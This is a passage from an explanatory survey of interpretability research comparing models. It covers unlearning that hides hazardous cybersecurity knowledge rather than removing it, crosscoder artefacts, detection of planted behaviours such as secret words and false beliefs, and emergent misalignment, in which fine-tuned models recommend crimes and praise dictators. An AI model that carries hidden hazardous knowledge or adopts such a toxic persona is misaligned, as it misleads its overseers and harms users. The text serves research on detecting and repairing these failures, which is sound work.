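This diagnosis covers only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether priming switched on a mechanism that Llama already had or built a new one. The small number of examples is only weak evidence for the first, since checking one's work may be easy to learn from scratch. Patching between Llama before and after priming could help to distinguish the two.

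### Unlearning: knowledge that a model no longer shows

Refusal and reasoning training start with a model that doesn't show the behaviour, whereas *unlearning* starts with one that does. Developers take a model that has learned dangerous information, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and train it to behave as if it hadn't. Ideally, the result would match a model trained from scratch without the dangerous text, but retraining a large model this way is too expensive, so developers usually judge unlearning by whether the model now fails questions on the topic.

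In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked inside publicly available models to which others had applied unlearning. They found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes the main evidence.

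The models answered up to 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. The usual test shows four options and asks for a letter, and some unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also used a test that leaves out the letters and compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. On this test, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. Unlearning had damaged these models' ability to pick the letter more than their ability to recognise the answer.

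Comparing neurons before and after unlearning suggested two ways the knowledge gets hidden. In some models, cybersecurity text disrupts the computation, much as a trigger phrase sets off a planted behaviour. The methods that look most successful on the letter test work this way. In other models, the answer seems to form about halfway through the network, and the later layers suppress it just before the output. Both effects result from the training, not from deliberate underperformance by the model.

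A model that never saw the dangerous text might still beat 25% on the second test by using general knowledge of computers or clues in the wording of the options. It is hard to say how often this would happen without training such a model for comparison, and nobody is likely to do that at this scale. The test also doesn't show whether the other nine models lost the knowledge or hide it better.

### What real forgetting looks like

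Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, filled this gap on a small scale by building models whose knowledge is known in advance. Kaleem invented 156 people and taught two small language models the birthplaces of 108 of them. The task was then to unlearn 48 of these birthplaces. Three kinds of reference model mark out the possibilities:

- *Present*: the model learned the facts and never unlearned them.
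- *Absent*: the model trained on everything except the 48 facts.
- *Suppressed*: the model unlearned the facts, but only its upper layers could change, so the lower layers still encode them.

A test that can't distinguish a model that suppresses a fact from one that lacks it can't show that the fact is gone. Kaleem measured how well each test separates the two models by how often a randomly chosen fact scores higher in one than in the other, where 50% means the test doesn't separate them. Asking the question, in its original wording or a new one, reached only 51 to 58%, close to chance. Probes on the last layer reached 81 to 89%, and the speed at which a model relearned the facts reached 65 to 80%.

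Kaleem then applied these tests to models with ordinary unlearning, and the tests disagreed. One common method, *negative preference optimisation*, trains the model to disfavour the answers it should forget. Probes found little more in these models than in a model that had never seen the facts, yet they relearned the facts faster than that model did, scoring 58 to 69%. The low end of that range is weak evidence with only 48 facts, but a second method scored 82% on relearning while the probes again found almost nothing. A probe that finds almost nothing is therefore poor evidence that knowledge is gone, even when the same probe detects knowledge in the suppressed models.

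The simplest test, and perhaps the most useful, is to check how much probability a model gives to a person's true city of birth. A model that never learned the city has no reason to give it an especially low probability, so an especially low one is a sign that the model once had the knowledge. All the unlearned models showed this sign by a wide margin. In the smaller network, the absent model gave the right city an average log-probability of −9, compared with −33 and −36 in two models that had unlearned it with negative preference optimisation. Some of this was general damage, because the probability also fell for people the models had never been trained on, but it fell further for the 48 people targeted for unlearning.

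That outline shows that the model did not return to its state before learning the fact, but it doesn't show that the fact is still there. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) supports the weaker claim with the method Juneja and colleagues used on the BERTs. Here the method blends the weights of an unlearned model with those of a model retrained without the data. For most unlearning methods, a barrier on measures of forgetting separated the two models, even when both performed equally well. The exception was negative preference optimisation, which left a clear outline in Kaleem's models. These two findings about negative preference optimisation conflict, but the studies used different models and data, which may explain the conflict.

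The two studies also differ on where this method acts. In Shone and Dunlap's models, the answer emerged midway through the network and became less likely near the output. In the larger of Kaleem's two networks, the answer was already less likely by the middle layers than in the absent model. Kaleem's networks are tiny and the facts are artificial, so the study is better evidence about which tests to trust than about what unlearning does to a large model.

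### Absent, unused or suppressed?

The three meanings of "missing" fit some of these cases better than others:

| Behaviour | Model without it | Best reading | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity tracking | Base Llama | Present and in use, but weaker | Added heads account for over half of the improvement |
| Refusal | Base models | Parts present but unconnected | The patch may have carried the decision to refuse |
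| Reasoning | Base models | Largely present but unused | The reasoning model chose the moments |
| Hazardous knowledge | Unlearned models | Suppressed in most of those tested | No comparison with large models that never had it |

In entity tracking, the base model already had the mechanism and used it, and fine-tuning made it more accurate, so this case does not really belong under any of the three. This kind of failure is the easiest for a developer to fix, because more training on almost any task that uses the mechanism might help.

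None of the four is a clear case of a computation that never formed, like the running sum in the failing multiplication network. Llama's missing habits in Countdown might be one, but the evidence doesn't settle it. Clear cases are lacking partly because large models learn a great deal in pretraining that fine-tuning can build on. The method is also biased, because a patch can only work if the receiving model can use what it gets, so successful patches nearly always point to a mechanism that was partly there. A failed patch is much harder to interpret, because the receiving model may lack the rest of the mechanism or may just encode it differently.

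## Chat models and their base models: crosscoders and false differences

Patching is useful when researchers already suspect particular heads or neurons. When they don't, they can search with a crosscoder, which measures how much each latent in its shared dictionary contributes to each model's activations. Many of the differences in the early results turned out to come from the crosscoder itself, although those results had looked very clean.

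### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder takes the activations of both models at the same layer for the same text. For each latent, it computes a single strength *f* from the two sets of activations:

*f* = max(0, *p* · *h*(base) + *q* · *h*(chat) + *c*)

Here *h*(base) and *h*(chat) are the activations, and the crosscoder learns *p*, *q* and *c* for each latent. Most latents have a strength of zero on any one token.

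Each latent also has two *decoders*, one vector for each model. The crosscoder rebuilds a model's activations by multiplying that model's decoders by the strengths and adding them up, along with a constant. The strengths are the same for both models, but the decoders can differ. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce

loss = error in rebuilding *h*(base) + error in rebuilding *h*(chat) + *λ* × sum of *f* × (length of base decoder + length of chat decoder)

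The last term is the *sparsity penalty*, which pushes the crosscoder to use few latents for each token. This version is called an L1 penalty, and *λ* sets its weight.

If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base decoder has no use and should shrink to nothing. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compared the lengths of the two decoders:

ratio = ½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / the larger of the two lengths)

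The ratio is 0 when the chat decoder has zero length, 0.5 when the two decoders have equal length, and 1 when the base decoder has zero length. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a latent "chat-only" if its ratio is above 0.9, "base-only" if it is below 0.1, and "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

For a small example, suppose that activations have only two numbers and the crosscoder has two latents, one for cooking and one for refusing:

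| Latent | Strength on this token | Base decoder | Chat decoder | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooking | 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Refusing | 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 |

The rebuilt base activations are 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 0) = (3, 0), and the rebuilt chat activations are 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 2) = (3, 4). The sparsity penalty is *λ* × (3 × 2 + 2 × 2) = 10*λ*.

Suppose the true activations are (3, 1) in the base model and (3, 4) in the chat model. The crosscoder has reconstructed the chat model's activations perfectly but missed the 1 in the base model's, for a squared error of 1. By the ratio, refusing looks chat-only, even though the base model has the same direction at a quarter of the strength.

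### Two ways to get a false difference

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder of this kind on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and of its chat version. The crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, but relatively few seemed to represent anything a person could recognise. The researchers traced the problem to the sparsity penalty, which can produce false chat-only latents in two ways.

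They call one of these *complete shrinkage*. In the example, suppose *λ* is 2 and the crosscoder uses squared error. Ignoring the base model's weak refusal signal adds an error of 1 to the loss. Rebuilding it in full removes that error but adds a penalty of 2, and a partial rebuild is no better than ignoring it. For the chat model's stronger signal, ignoring it would add 16 to the loss, while rebuilding it in full would add only 8. The crosscoder therefore keeps the chat decoder and shrinks the base decoder to zero.

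The penalty falls unusually heavily on short decoders because it adds the two lengths. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, trained on both models' activations joined end to end, would use the length of the joined decoder, √(base² + chat²). If the chat decoder has length 2, giving the base decoder a length of 0.1 raises that length from 2 to only 2.0025, but raises the sum from 2 to 2.1, an increase 40 times as large. Adding the lengths therefore pushes short decoders towards zero, which helps to sort latents neatly into base-only, shared and chat-only groups but also removes weak base decoders that should have stayed.

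The other artefact is *latent decoupling*, in which one concept splits into two latents. The cooking latent adds a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 before multiplying by *λ*. The crosscoder could replace it with a base-only cooking latent and a chat-only one, each with strength 3 and length 1, for a total penalty of 3 + 3 = 6. Both versions also rebuild the activations equally well, so training doesn't favor the shared latent. But the split version makes it look as if each model has a cooking concept the other lacks.

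Splitting can even use fewer latents. Suppose a concept is sometimes active in both models, sometimes only in the base model and sometimes only in the chat model. An accurate dictionary would need three latents to describe this, but two give the same loss under the L1 penalty.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose decoders pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, so both models may represent some of these concepts in the same way but use them differently. In other pairs, the two latents were active in many of the same contexts, as decoupling predicts.

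### The scaling test

To find the false latents, Minder and colleagues checked whether a latent's chat decoder also helps to explain the base model's activations. For each latent, they found the number *β* that minimises

sum over tokens of |*β* × *f* × chat decoder − *h*(base)|²

They did the same with the chat model's activations, then divided the base model's *β* by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it about equally.

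In a simple case, *β* is the concept's strength in a model multiplied by the share of the latent's active tokens on which that model contains the concept. Suppose the chat model has the concept at strength 1 whenever the latent is active, while the base model has it at strength 0.8 half the time. Then *β* is 1 for the chat model and 0.4 for the base model, so the ratio of base to chat is 0.4.

A variant of the test distinguishes shrinkage from decoupling. To test for shrinkage, the researchers fit *β* to what the other latents leave unexplained. In the refusal example, the unexplained part is (0, 1) in the base model and (0, 4) in the chat model, so the base-to-chat ratio is 0.25. To test for decoupling, they fit *β* to the rebuilt activations. If a base-only twin has rebuilt the same concept, the ratio is close to 1.

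A chat-only latent counted as truly chat-specific if it scored below 0.2 on the shrinkage test and below 0.5 on the decoupling test. Most of the 3,176 latents failed. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, and a latent could pass even if the base model had the concept at nearly a fifth of its strength in the chat model. A "chat-specific" concept is therefore much stronger in the chat model but may still be present in the base model.

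### BatchTopK

The remedy was to replace the L1 penalty with *BatchTopK*, which limits how many latents can be active at once. For each token in a batch of *n*, the crosscoder multiplies each latent's activation *f* by the sum of its base and chat decoder lengths. It keeps the activations with the *n* × *k* largest products across the batch and sets the rest to zero, so each token has *k* active latents on average.

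This addresses both artefacts. The loss doesn't penalise decoder length, so a short but useful base decoder can remain. Splitting a concept across two latents also uses two of the limited places, while a shared latent would need only one.

Minder and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with about 100 active latents per token, the same as the L1 crosscoder. It produced fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed the scaling test. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest ratios from each crosscoder, more of the BatchTopK latents passed at every cut-off the researchers tried. The same pattern appeared in two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

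BatchTopK has a bias of its own, towards shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model contributes 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK selects it over a chat-only latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. The researchers tried removing this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. They got more chat-only latents, but more of these were split concepts, so the number of genuine ones did not rise.

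### Do the latents matter for behaviour?

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have no effect on its answers. Minder and colleagues tested for an effect by building hybrids of the base and chat models. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the contributions of chosen latents, and fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the hybrid's next-token predictions were from the chat model's. The gap was largest with no latents added, and the reduction in the gap is the recovery ratio from the repair test.

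In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 latents with the higher ratios closed 50% of the gap on the first few tokens of the answer, and the other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half, so the ratio identified the important latents only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Choosing latents by the scaling test instead made the L1 crosscoder perform nearly as well as the BatchTopK one, so it had captured the differences between the models even though the ratio did not pick them out.

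With all their latents, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap on the first few tokens but only 59% over the full answer. Over the full answer, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the part it rebuilt. A list of chat-only latents can therefore leave out much of what makes a chat model behave differently.

These hybrids use the chat model's upper layers, so they show which information those layers need, but not whether the base model's own upper layers could use it. The patching experiments on refusal and reasoning addressed that second question.

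### The latents that survived

The chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder were much easier to interpret. Several concerned refusal, but they responded to different reasons for refusing, so a researcher looking for a single refusal latent would miss these differences. One was active on requests for harmful instructions. Another responded to stereotypes; its activation was 48 when a user expressed dislike of French people and zero when a user asked how to build a bomb.

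Another latent was active on questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation was 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Other latents were active when the user stated something false, left out necessary information or asked for an answer of a certain length.

About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid the chat model's activations at these markers and the base model's everywhere else. This worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. Much of the information that makes the model behave like an assistant therefore seems to be stored at the markers, which hardly occur in ordinary text.

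The crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations, so it doesn't show whether chat training created these refusal latents. Minder and colleagues list this as a significant limitation.

### Training on the difference alone

Members of the same team later questioned whether crosscoders are needed. They trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations, *h*(chat) − *h*(base). Anything the models represent identically cancels before training begins, so the autoencoder doesn't need latents for it. In the refusal example, the difference is (3, 4) − (3, 1) = (0, 3), where the cooking component is zero.

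On the same pair of Gemma models, this autoencoder's latents closed 88% of the gap in predictions, and the part it failed to rebuild closed 30%. For the crosscoder, both figures were about 60%. A version of the autoencoder with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so the advantage was not just a result of having more latents.

This is a good reason to use subtraction, the simpler method, when a researcher wants to know what makes two closely related models behave differently. But a difference can be hard to interpret without knowing what either model was doing. A latent for a rise of 3 in refusal looks the same whether refusal rose from 0 to 3 or from 1 to 4. Subtraction also requires the two models to use the same coordinates, which rules out most comparisons between models of different designs. The evidence for the higher recovery comes from one pair of models, and nobody knew the right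 answer for that pair beforehand.

### Delta-Crosscoder: finding small changes

The bias towards shared latents is a bigger problem when fine-tuning changes only one narrow behaviour. The change may appear on few tokens and contribute little to the overall error, so the crosscoder can reach a low error without representing it. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with three changes to the BatchTopK version.

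The dictionary has two parts. A fifth of the latents are for shared concepts, with a generous limit on how many can be active, and the rest are for differences, with a tighter limit. An extra term in the loss then measures how well the latents in the second part predict the difference between the two models' activations:

delta loss = |(*h*(tuned) − *h*(base)) − sum of *f* × (tuned decoder − base decoder)|²

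Because the shared latents don't count in this sum, they can't absorb the difference.

The third change is to the training text. The researchers sampled 200,000 general prompts and had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. They then ran both models on all the prompts and answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain traces of its odd behaviour, so the relevant activations appear more often, even if the researchers don't know what the behaviour is.

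They tested the method on ten models that other researchers had narrowly fine-tuned to have a known behaviour, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word or a fondness for cats. For each model, they took the three difference latents most specific to the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if steering with the latent and the text that most activated it both pointed to the planted behaviour.

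Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. The next-best method, a crosscoder that forces some latents to have identical decoders in both models, succeeded on six. BatchTopK succeeded on four with 400 active latents per token, and on four or five with 200 (the paper gives both numbers).

In the baking case, the strongest latent also had a clear effect on the base model. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when the researchers steered it with the latent. The result for the cat-loving model was weaker. Steering had little consistent effect on general prompts, and it made the base model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. Counting this as a success is a little generous, although the text that most activated the latent did contain cats and the number patterns from the fine-tuning data.

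Ten models is also a small sample for ranking methods. Delta-Crosscoder and the next-best method had different results on four models, and Delta-Crosscoder did better on all four. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would still do better on all four one time in eight.

Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0% for their method, Delta-Crosscoder, and 40% for the next best, but these figures are rates of missed behaviours. A false positive is a latent that the method flags but that turns out not to matter. Delta-Crosscoder had many of these, since in most cases only the top one of the three flagged latents affected the behaviour. This isn't a serious problem when a researcher has only three latents to check.

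The researchers also ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama model to check for false differences, and it found none. For each difference latent, they measured the tuned decoder's share of the two decoders' combined length, where 0.5 means equal. Every share fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This check is useful but easy to pass, because the two copies have identical activations. A model fine-tuned on harmless text would be a harder control, since its activations would differ from the original's without any planted behaviour to find.

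### Dedicated latents for models of different designs

A developer may also want to compare a new model with one from another company. The two models can divide text into different tokens and represent concepts along unrelated directions. A crosscoder can handle unrelated directions because each model has its own decoders, but the tokens must first be matched. If one model reads "1989" as one token and the other reads it as "198" and "9", Jiralerspong and Bricken match the two stretches of text and compare the activations at the last token of each. This worked for about 99% of 1,000 sample texts.

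Their method, the *dedicated feature crosscoder*, reserves some latents for each model before training starts. With two models, A and B, and 131,072 latents, the main version reserves 6,554 for each model and shares the remaining 117,964. A latent reserved for A has no decoder for B, so B's error can't influence it.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary meant to pair every French word with an English one. Such a dictionary might translate *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation" and hide the fact that English has no such word. The new crosscoder is like a dictionary that also has a French-only section, where *dépaysement* can go.

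Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether the shared section matched up the two models by taking a steering vector that made Llama sycophantic and translating it for Qwen. They found the ten shared latents closest to the vector in Llama and averaged their decoders in Qwen, weighted by closeness. Steering Qwen with the result produced very similar flattery.

They then examined two pairs of models:

| Model | Other model in the pair | Reserved latent | Effect of steering |
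| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | More: propaganda. Less: a franker answer about Tiananmen Square |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | American exceptionalism | More: claims of American superiority. Less: no clear effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Refusal on copyright grounds | More: refuses to give a sandwich recipe. Less: attempts song lyrics |
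| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | More: propaganda. Less: reduced censorship |

The researchers tested the Qwen and Llama latents on 30 prompts at several steering strengths. Each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

The copyright latent is the most interesting of these because the researchers had not expected it. Earlier work on censorship had led them to look for political latents. Turning the copyright latent down removed the refusal, but the model then mostly invented the lyrics instead of reproducing the protected text. The latent therefore controls refusal and has little to do with what the model remembers.

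The Llama result is harder to interpret. Adding the latent produces nationalist claims, but suppressing it changes little, so there is no evidence that Llama's ordinary answers depend on it. The DeepSeek result does not independently replicate the Qwen result, because the DeepSeek model in this comparison is built on Qwen3-8B.

### How many of the reserved latents are real?

In a standard crosscoder, a high ratio is at least weak evidence that a latent belongs to one model. In a dedicated feature crosscoder, the researchers decide in advance how many latents are exclusive, so even two identical models would end up with 13,108 "exclusive" latents. The exclusive label is therefore not evidence that a latent belongs to one model, and researchers have to check this afterwards.

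Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the method on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The method found more of these exclusive concepts than the standard crosscoder did, but usually had a higher false-positive rate. Some of the false positives were shared concepts placed in the wrong section, and others matched no concept. The researchers consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety work, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

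The researchers report that most of the reserved latents in the real models did not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. They had a language model describe each latent and flag those that sounded harmful, then tested the flagged latents with steering. This makes the search manageable, but it would miss a harmful latent whose description sounded harmless.

They also gave latents an *exclusivity score*. They trained a separate linear translation between the two models' activations, used it to translate a latent's decoder from one model to the other, and steered both models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 then rated how similar the effects were, with less similar effects scoring higher, up to 5. The main latents in the table all scored 5.

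A high score can also mean that the translation failed. One latent made Llama write about floating islands, while its translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". This latent got the top score, although Qwen's training data surely included text about floating islands. Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to representation, and say that an exclusive latent for party alignment in Qwen does not mean that Llama lacks the concept.

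The method also does not always find the same latents. Across five training runs with different random seeds or numbers of reserved latents, the party-alignment latent appeared every time and the American exceptionalism latent appeared four times. Narrower political latents, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three runs. If an auditor trains one crosscoder and finds no differences between the models, that is therefore weak evidence that none exist. The researchers also had trouble applying the method to base models and their fine-tuned versions, so it does not replace Delta-Crosscoder.

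### Can counts of latents explain performance?

Some comparisons summarise their latents as percentages. A 2025 study used a crosscoder to compare the chat model Gemma-2-9b-it with a version trained further using SimPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. It reported a 32.8% increase for safety and a 68.5% decrease for managing hallucinations.

Percentages of this kind come from sorting latents into categories and comparing how many favour each model. For example, 85 safety latents favouring the new model and 64 favouring the other would give +32.8%, and 17 against 54 in another category would give −68.5%. These figures don't measure how the models behave, so they don't show that the new model is a third safer or much more prone to making things up.

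The number of latents for a concept depends partly on the size of the dictionary. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from 5 to 32 times the number of activations, the one or two main latents for a planted behaviour became about six related ones, even though the behaviour had not changed. Latents also differ in how often they are active and how much they affect the output, so one important latent can outweigh twenty trivial ones. If the crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, many of the counted latents may not be real differences between the models.

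The labels also make differences between the models hard to interpret. A category such as "hallucination management" usually comes from a description of the text that activates the latents. If the new model has fewer latents in that category, it may be worse at managing hallucinations, it may manage them equally well with fewer latents, or it may have less need to manage them.

Researchers can use such counts to decide where to look, but they need a repair or removal test to explain a difference in performance. For example, they could add the new safety latents to the original model and measure how much of the gap in test scores closes.

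### What a crosscoder misses

Even a perfect crosscoder would describe only the concepts present at the layer it was trained on, so it would not show whether two models connect the same concepts differently.

Suppose a base model has one latent for harmful requests and another for refusing, the two are only weakly connected, and fine-tuning strengthens the connection without changing either concept. At an early layer, before the refusal latent activates, both models represent the harmful request in the same way, so the crosscoder finds a shared latent with a ratio of 0.5 and no sign of a difference.

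At a later layer, the result could be misleading. There, refusal is active in the chat model but inactive in the base model on the same token. A crosscoder gives each latent a single activation strength for both models, so a shared refusal latent can't be on in one and off in the other. The crosscoder therefore reconstructs the activations best by learning a separate refusal latent for the chat model. This makes it look as if fine-tuning created a new concept, when it only changed what triggers an existing one.

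The chat-only refusal latents in Gemma could have arisen this way, so they don't conflict with the earlier evidence that base models have the parts needed for refusal but don't connect them. A sparse autoencoder trained on activation differences would also show refusal at the later layer, but not the changed connection that caused it.

A researcher can test directly for a changed connection by activating the latent for harmful requests by the same amount in both models and measuring how much activity in the refusal direction rises in each.

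## Emergent misalignment: why one fine-tuned model turns harmful and another does not

Fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that models trained this way start to praise dictators and recommend crimes in response to questions that have nothing to do with code.

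### Three copies of one model

Betley and colleagues compared the model trained on insecure code with two other models. They trained one on secure code, and it did not become broadly harmful. They trained the other on the same kind of insecure code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course, and it showed little of the broad harm.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the harmful copy gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked for showing interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure better indicates how far the harm spreads.

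The secure and teaching copies are good controls for the harmful one. The secure copy rules out training on code as the cause, and the teaching copy rules out the insecure code itself, since its training answers were nearly identical to those of the harmful copy. The remaining difference is what the request implies about the assistant. An assistant is being helpful when it gives flawed code to a teacher who asked for it, but not when it slips the same flaws into a stranger's program.

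This evidence is purely behavioural. It identifies a cause in the training data but doesn't show what that data changed inside the model.

The teaching copy also learned some of the broad misaligned behaviour, but rarely showed it outside the context it was trained in. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that such models still write insecure code about as often as the harmful ones. With a standing instruction saying that the user was teaching a class on cybersecurity, the teaching models also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions a small fraction of the time. The original model gave none under the same instruction. The internals of the teaching copy may therefore differ from those of the harmful copy mainly in what triggers the behaviour.

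### Finding the latents that changed

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) examined the internals of GPT-4o. They first extended the comparison between misaligned and aligned models beyond code, to health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each topic, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Copies of GPT-4o trained on the wrong answers became misaligned, while copies trained on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

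They then searched for the internal difference in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its pretraining data. The same dictionary served for every model.
2. They ran GPT-4o and the fine-tuned copies on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They kept the top 1,000.
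3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents and kept the ten that made it most misaligned, with the strength set so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They then steered the misaligned copies in the opposite direction.
4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The strongest of the ten was latent #10, named for its tenth-largest rise. It is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters and on role-play *jailbreaks* (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training). Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their misalignment.

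The subtraction result is more informative than the addition result. Adding a latent for villains' speech would probably make any model talk like a villain, whether or not fine-tuning had made use of it. Wang and colleagues had also chosen the ten latents for this kind of effect, and not for whether subtracting them made misaligned models behave better, so subtraction was a fresh test.

Other latents changed besides the toxic persona one. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. A latent for sarcasm in fiction was more active in copies trained on obviously wrong answers, which also gave more absurd answers, while a latent for understatement was more active in copies trained on subtly wrong answers. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. The misaligned copies therefore differ from each other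 in ways that a single misalignment score doesn't show.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, and it also became misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes contained references to taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona". This evidence for personas is behavioural, because written reasoning is part of a model's output, but it is consistent with the evidence from the latents.

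### An early warning, and a quick reversal

The change in the toxic persona latent separated every misaligned copy from every aligned one. This result is partly circular, because the researchers had ranked the latents using nine of the misaligned copies. A harder test used mixtures of good and bad data. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the data was bad for subtly wrong health advice, and 75% for insecure code. The latent's activation rose substantially with only 5% bad data, when the models still scored 0% for misalignment.

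Monitoring this latent would have given a developer an early warning. But the models at 5% did not misbehave on the test, so the same reading could count as a false alarm. The reading is most useful as a reason to inspect the data.

Wang and colleagues describe their own case as relatively straightforward. They knew which behaviour to look for, had prompts that produced it, and compared models separated by only a brief fine-tuning, which is why an ordinary sparse autoencoder was enough and they did not need a crosscoder. They also tried ranking the latents on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still came in the top 100, although confirming that they mattered would have required knowing the behaviour. (In later work, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*,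 turned to attribution.)

Narrow fine-tuning may also cause changes that are unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that it leaves strong biases in a model's activations that reveal the training topic. They suspect overfitting, because mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data largely removed the biases. A latent that stands out after training on 6,000 similar examples might be much harder to find after long, varied training.

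Reversing the misalignment took very little data. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model for 35 more steps with four examples each. They report this as 120 examples, although 35 × 4 is 140. Training on secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, a single borderline answer, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

Such a quick reversal suggests that the fine-tuning had not destroyed the model's ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't show that the harmful behaviour is gone. After longer training, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another topic mainly suppresses the spread of the misalignment, whereas data from the same topic comes closer to undoing the original fine-tuning. Measuring how quickly each repaired model turned harmful again would help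 to test this.

### What the misaligned model loses

Ranking latents by how much they rise misses those that fine-tuning switched off. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported a search of the 1,000 latents that fell most. Many of the latents that best restored good behaviour concern giving advice or answering questions.

The latent that fell most, #−1, was also the best at repairing the misaligned models. Adding it back brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all of them, while every other latent that helped also made answers less coherent. It is most active on the marker that begins each assistant reply, and in web text it responds to instructional writing like ChatGPT's. The crosscoder work on Gemma also found much of the information behind assistant-like behaviour at such markers.

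The harmful model may lack whatever normally keeps it in the role of a helpful assistant. But losing that role does not seem to be enough by itself to make a model misaligned. Many of these latents made a misaligned model behave well when added, but did little to make the original GPT-4o misaligned when subtracted. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective, and the persona latents as active drivers of the harm.

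The researchers also used a fairly strong repair, adding the latent at every token at 0.4 times the typical size of the model's activations. Pushing a misaligned model that strongly towards neutral, practical prose might improve its answers even if losing this latent had not caused the problem. Adding a smaller amount, matched to what each model had lost, would test the diagnosis better.

### One direction in several models

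GPT-4o's weights are not public, so outside researchers needed smaller models with the same behaviour. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced them by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme sports advice. According to Wang and colleagues, the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Some 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

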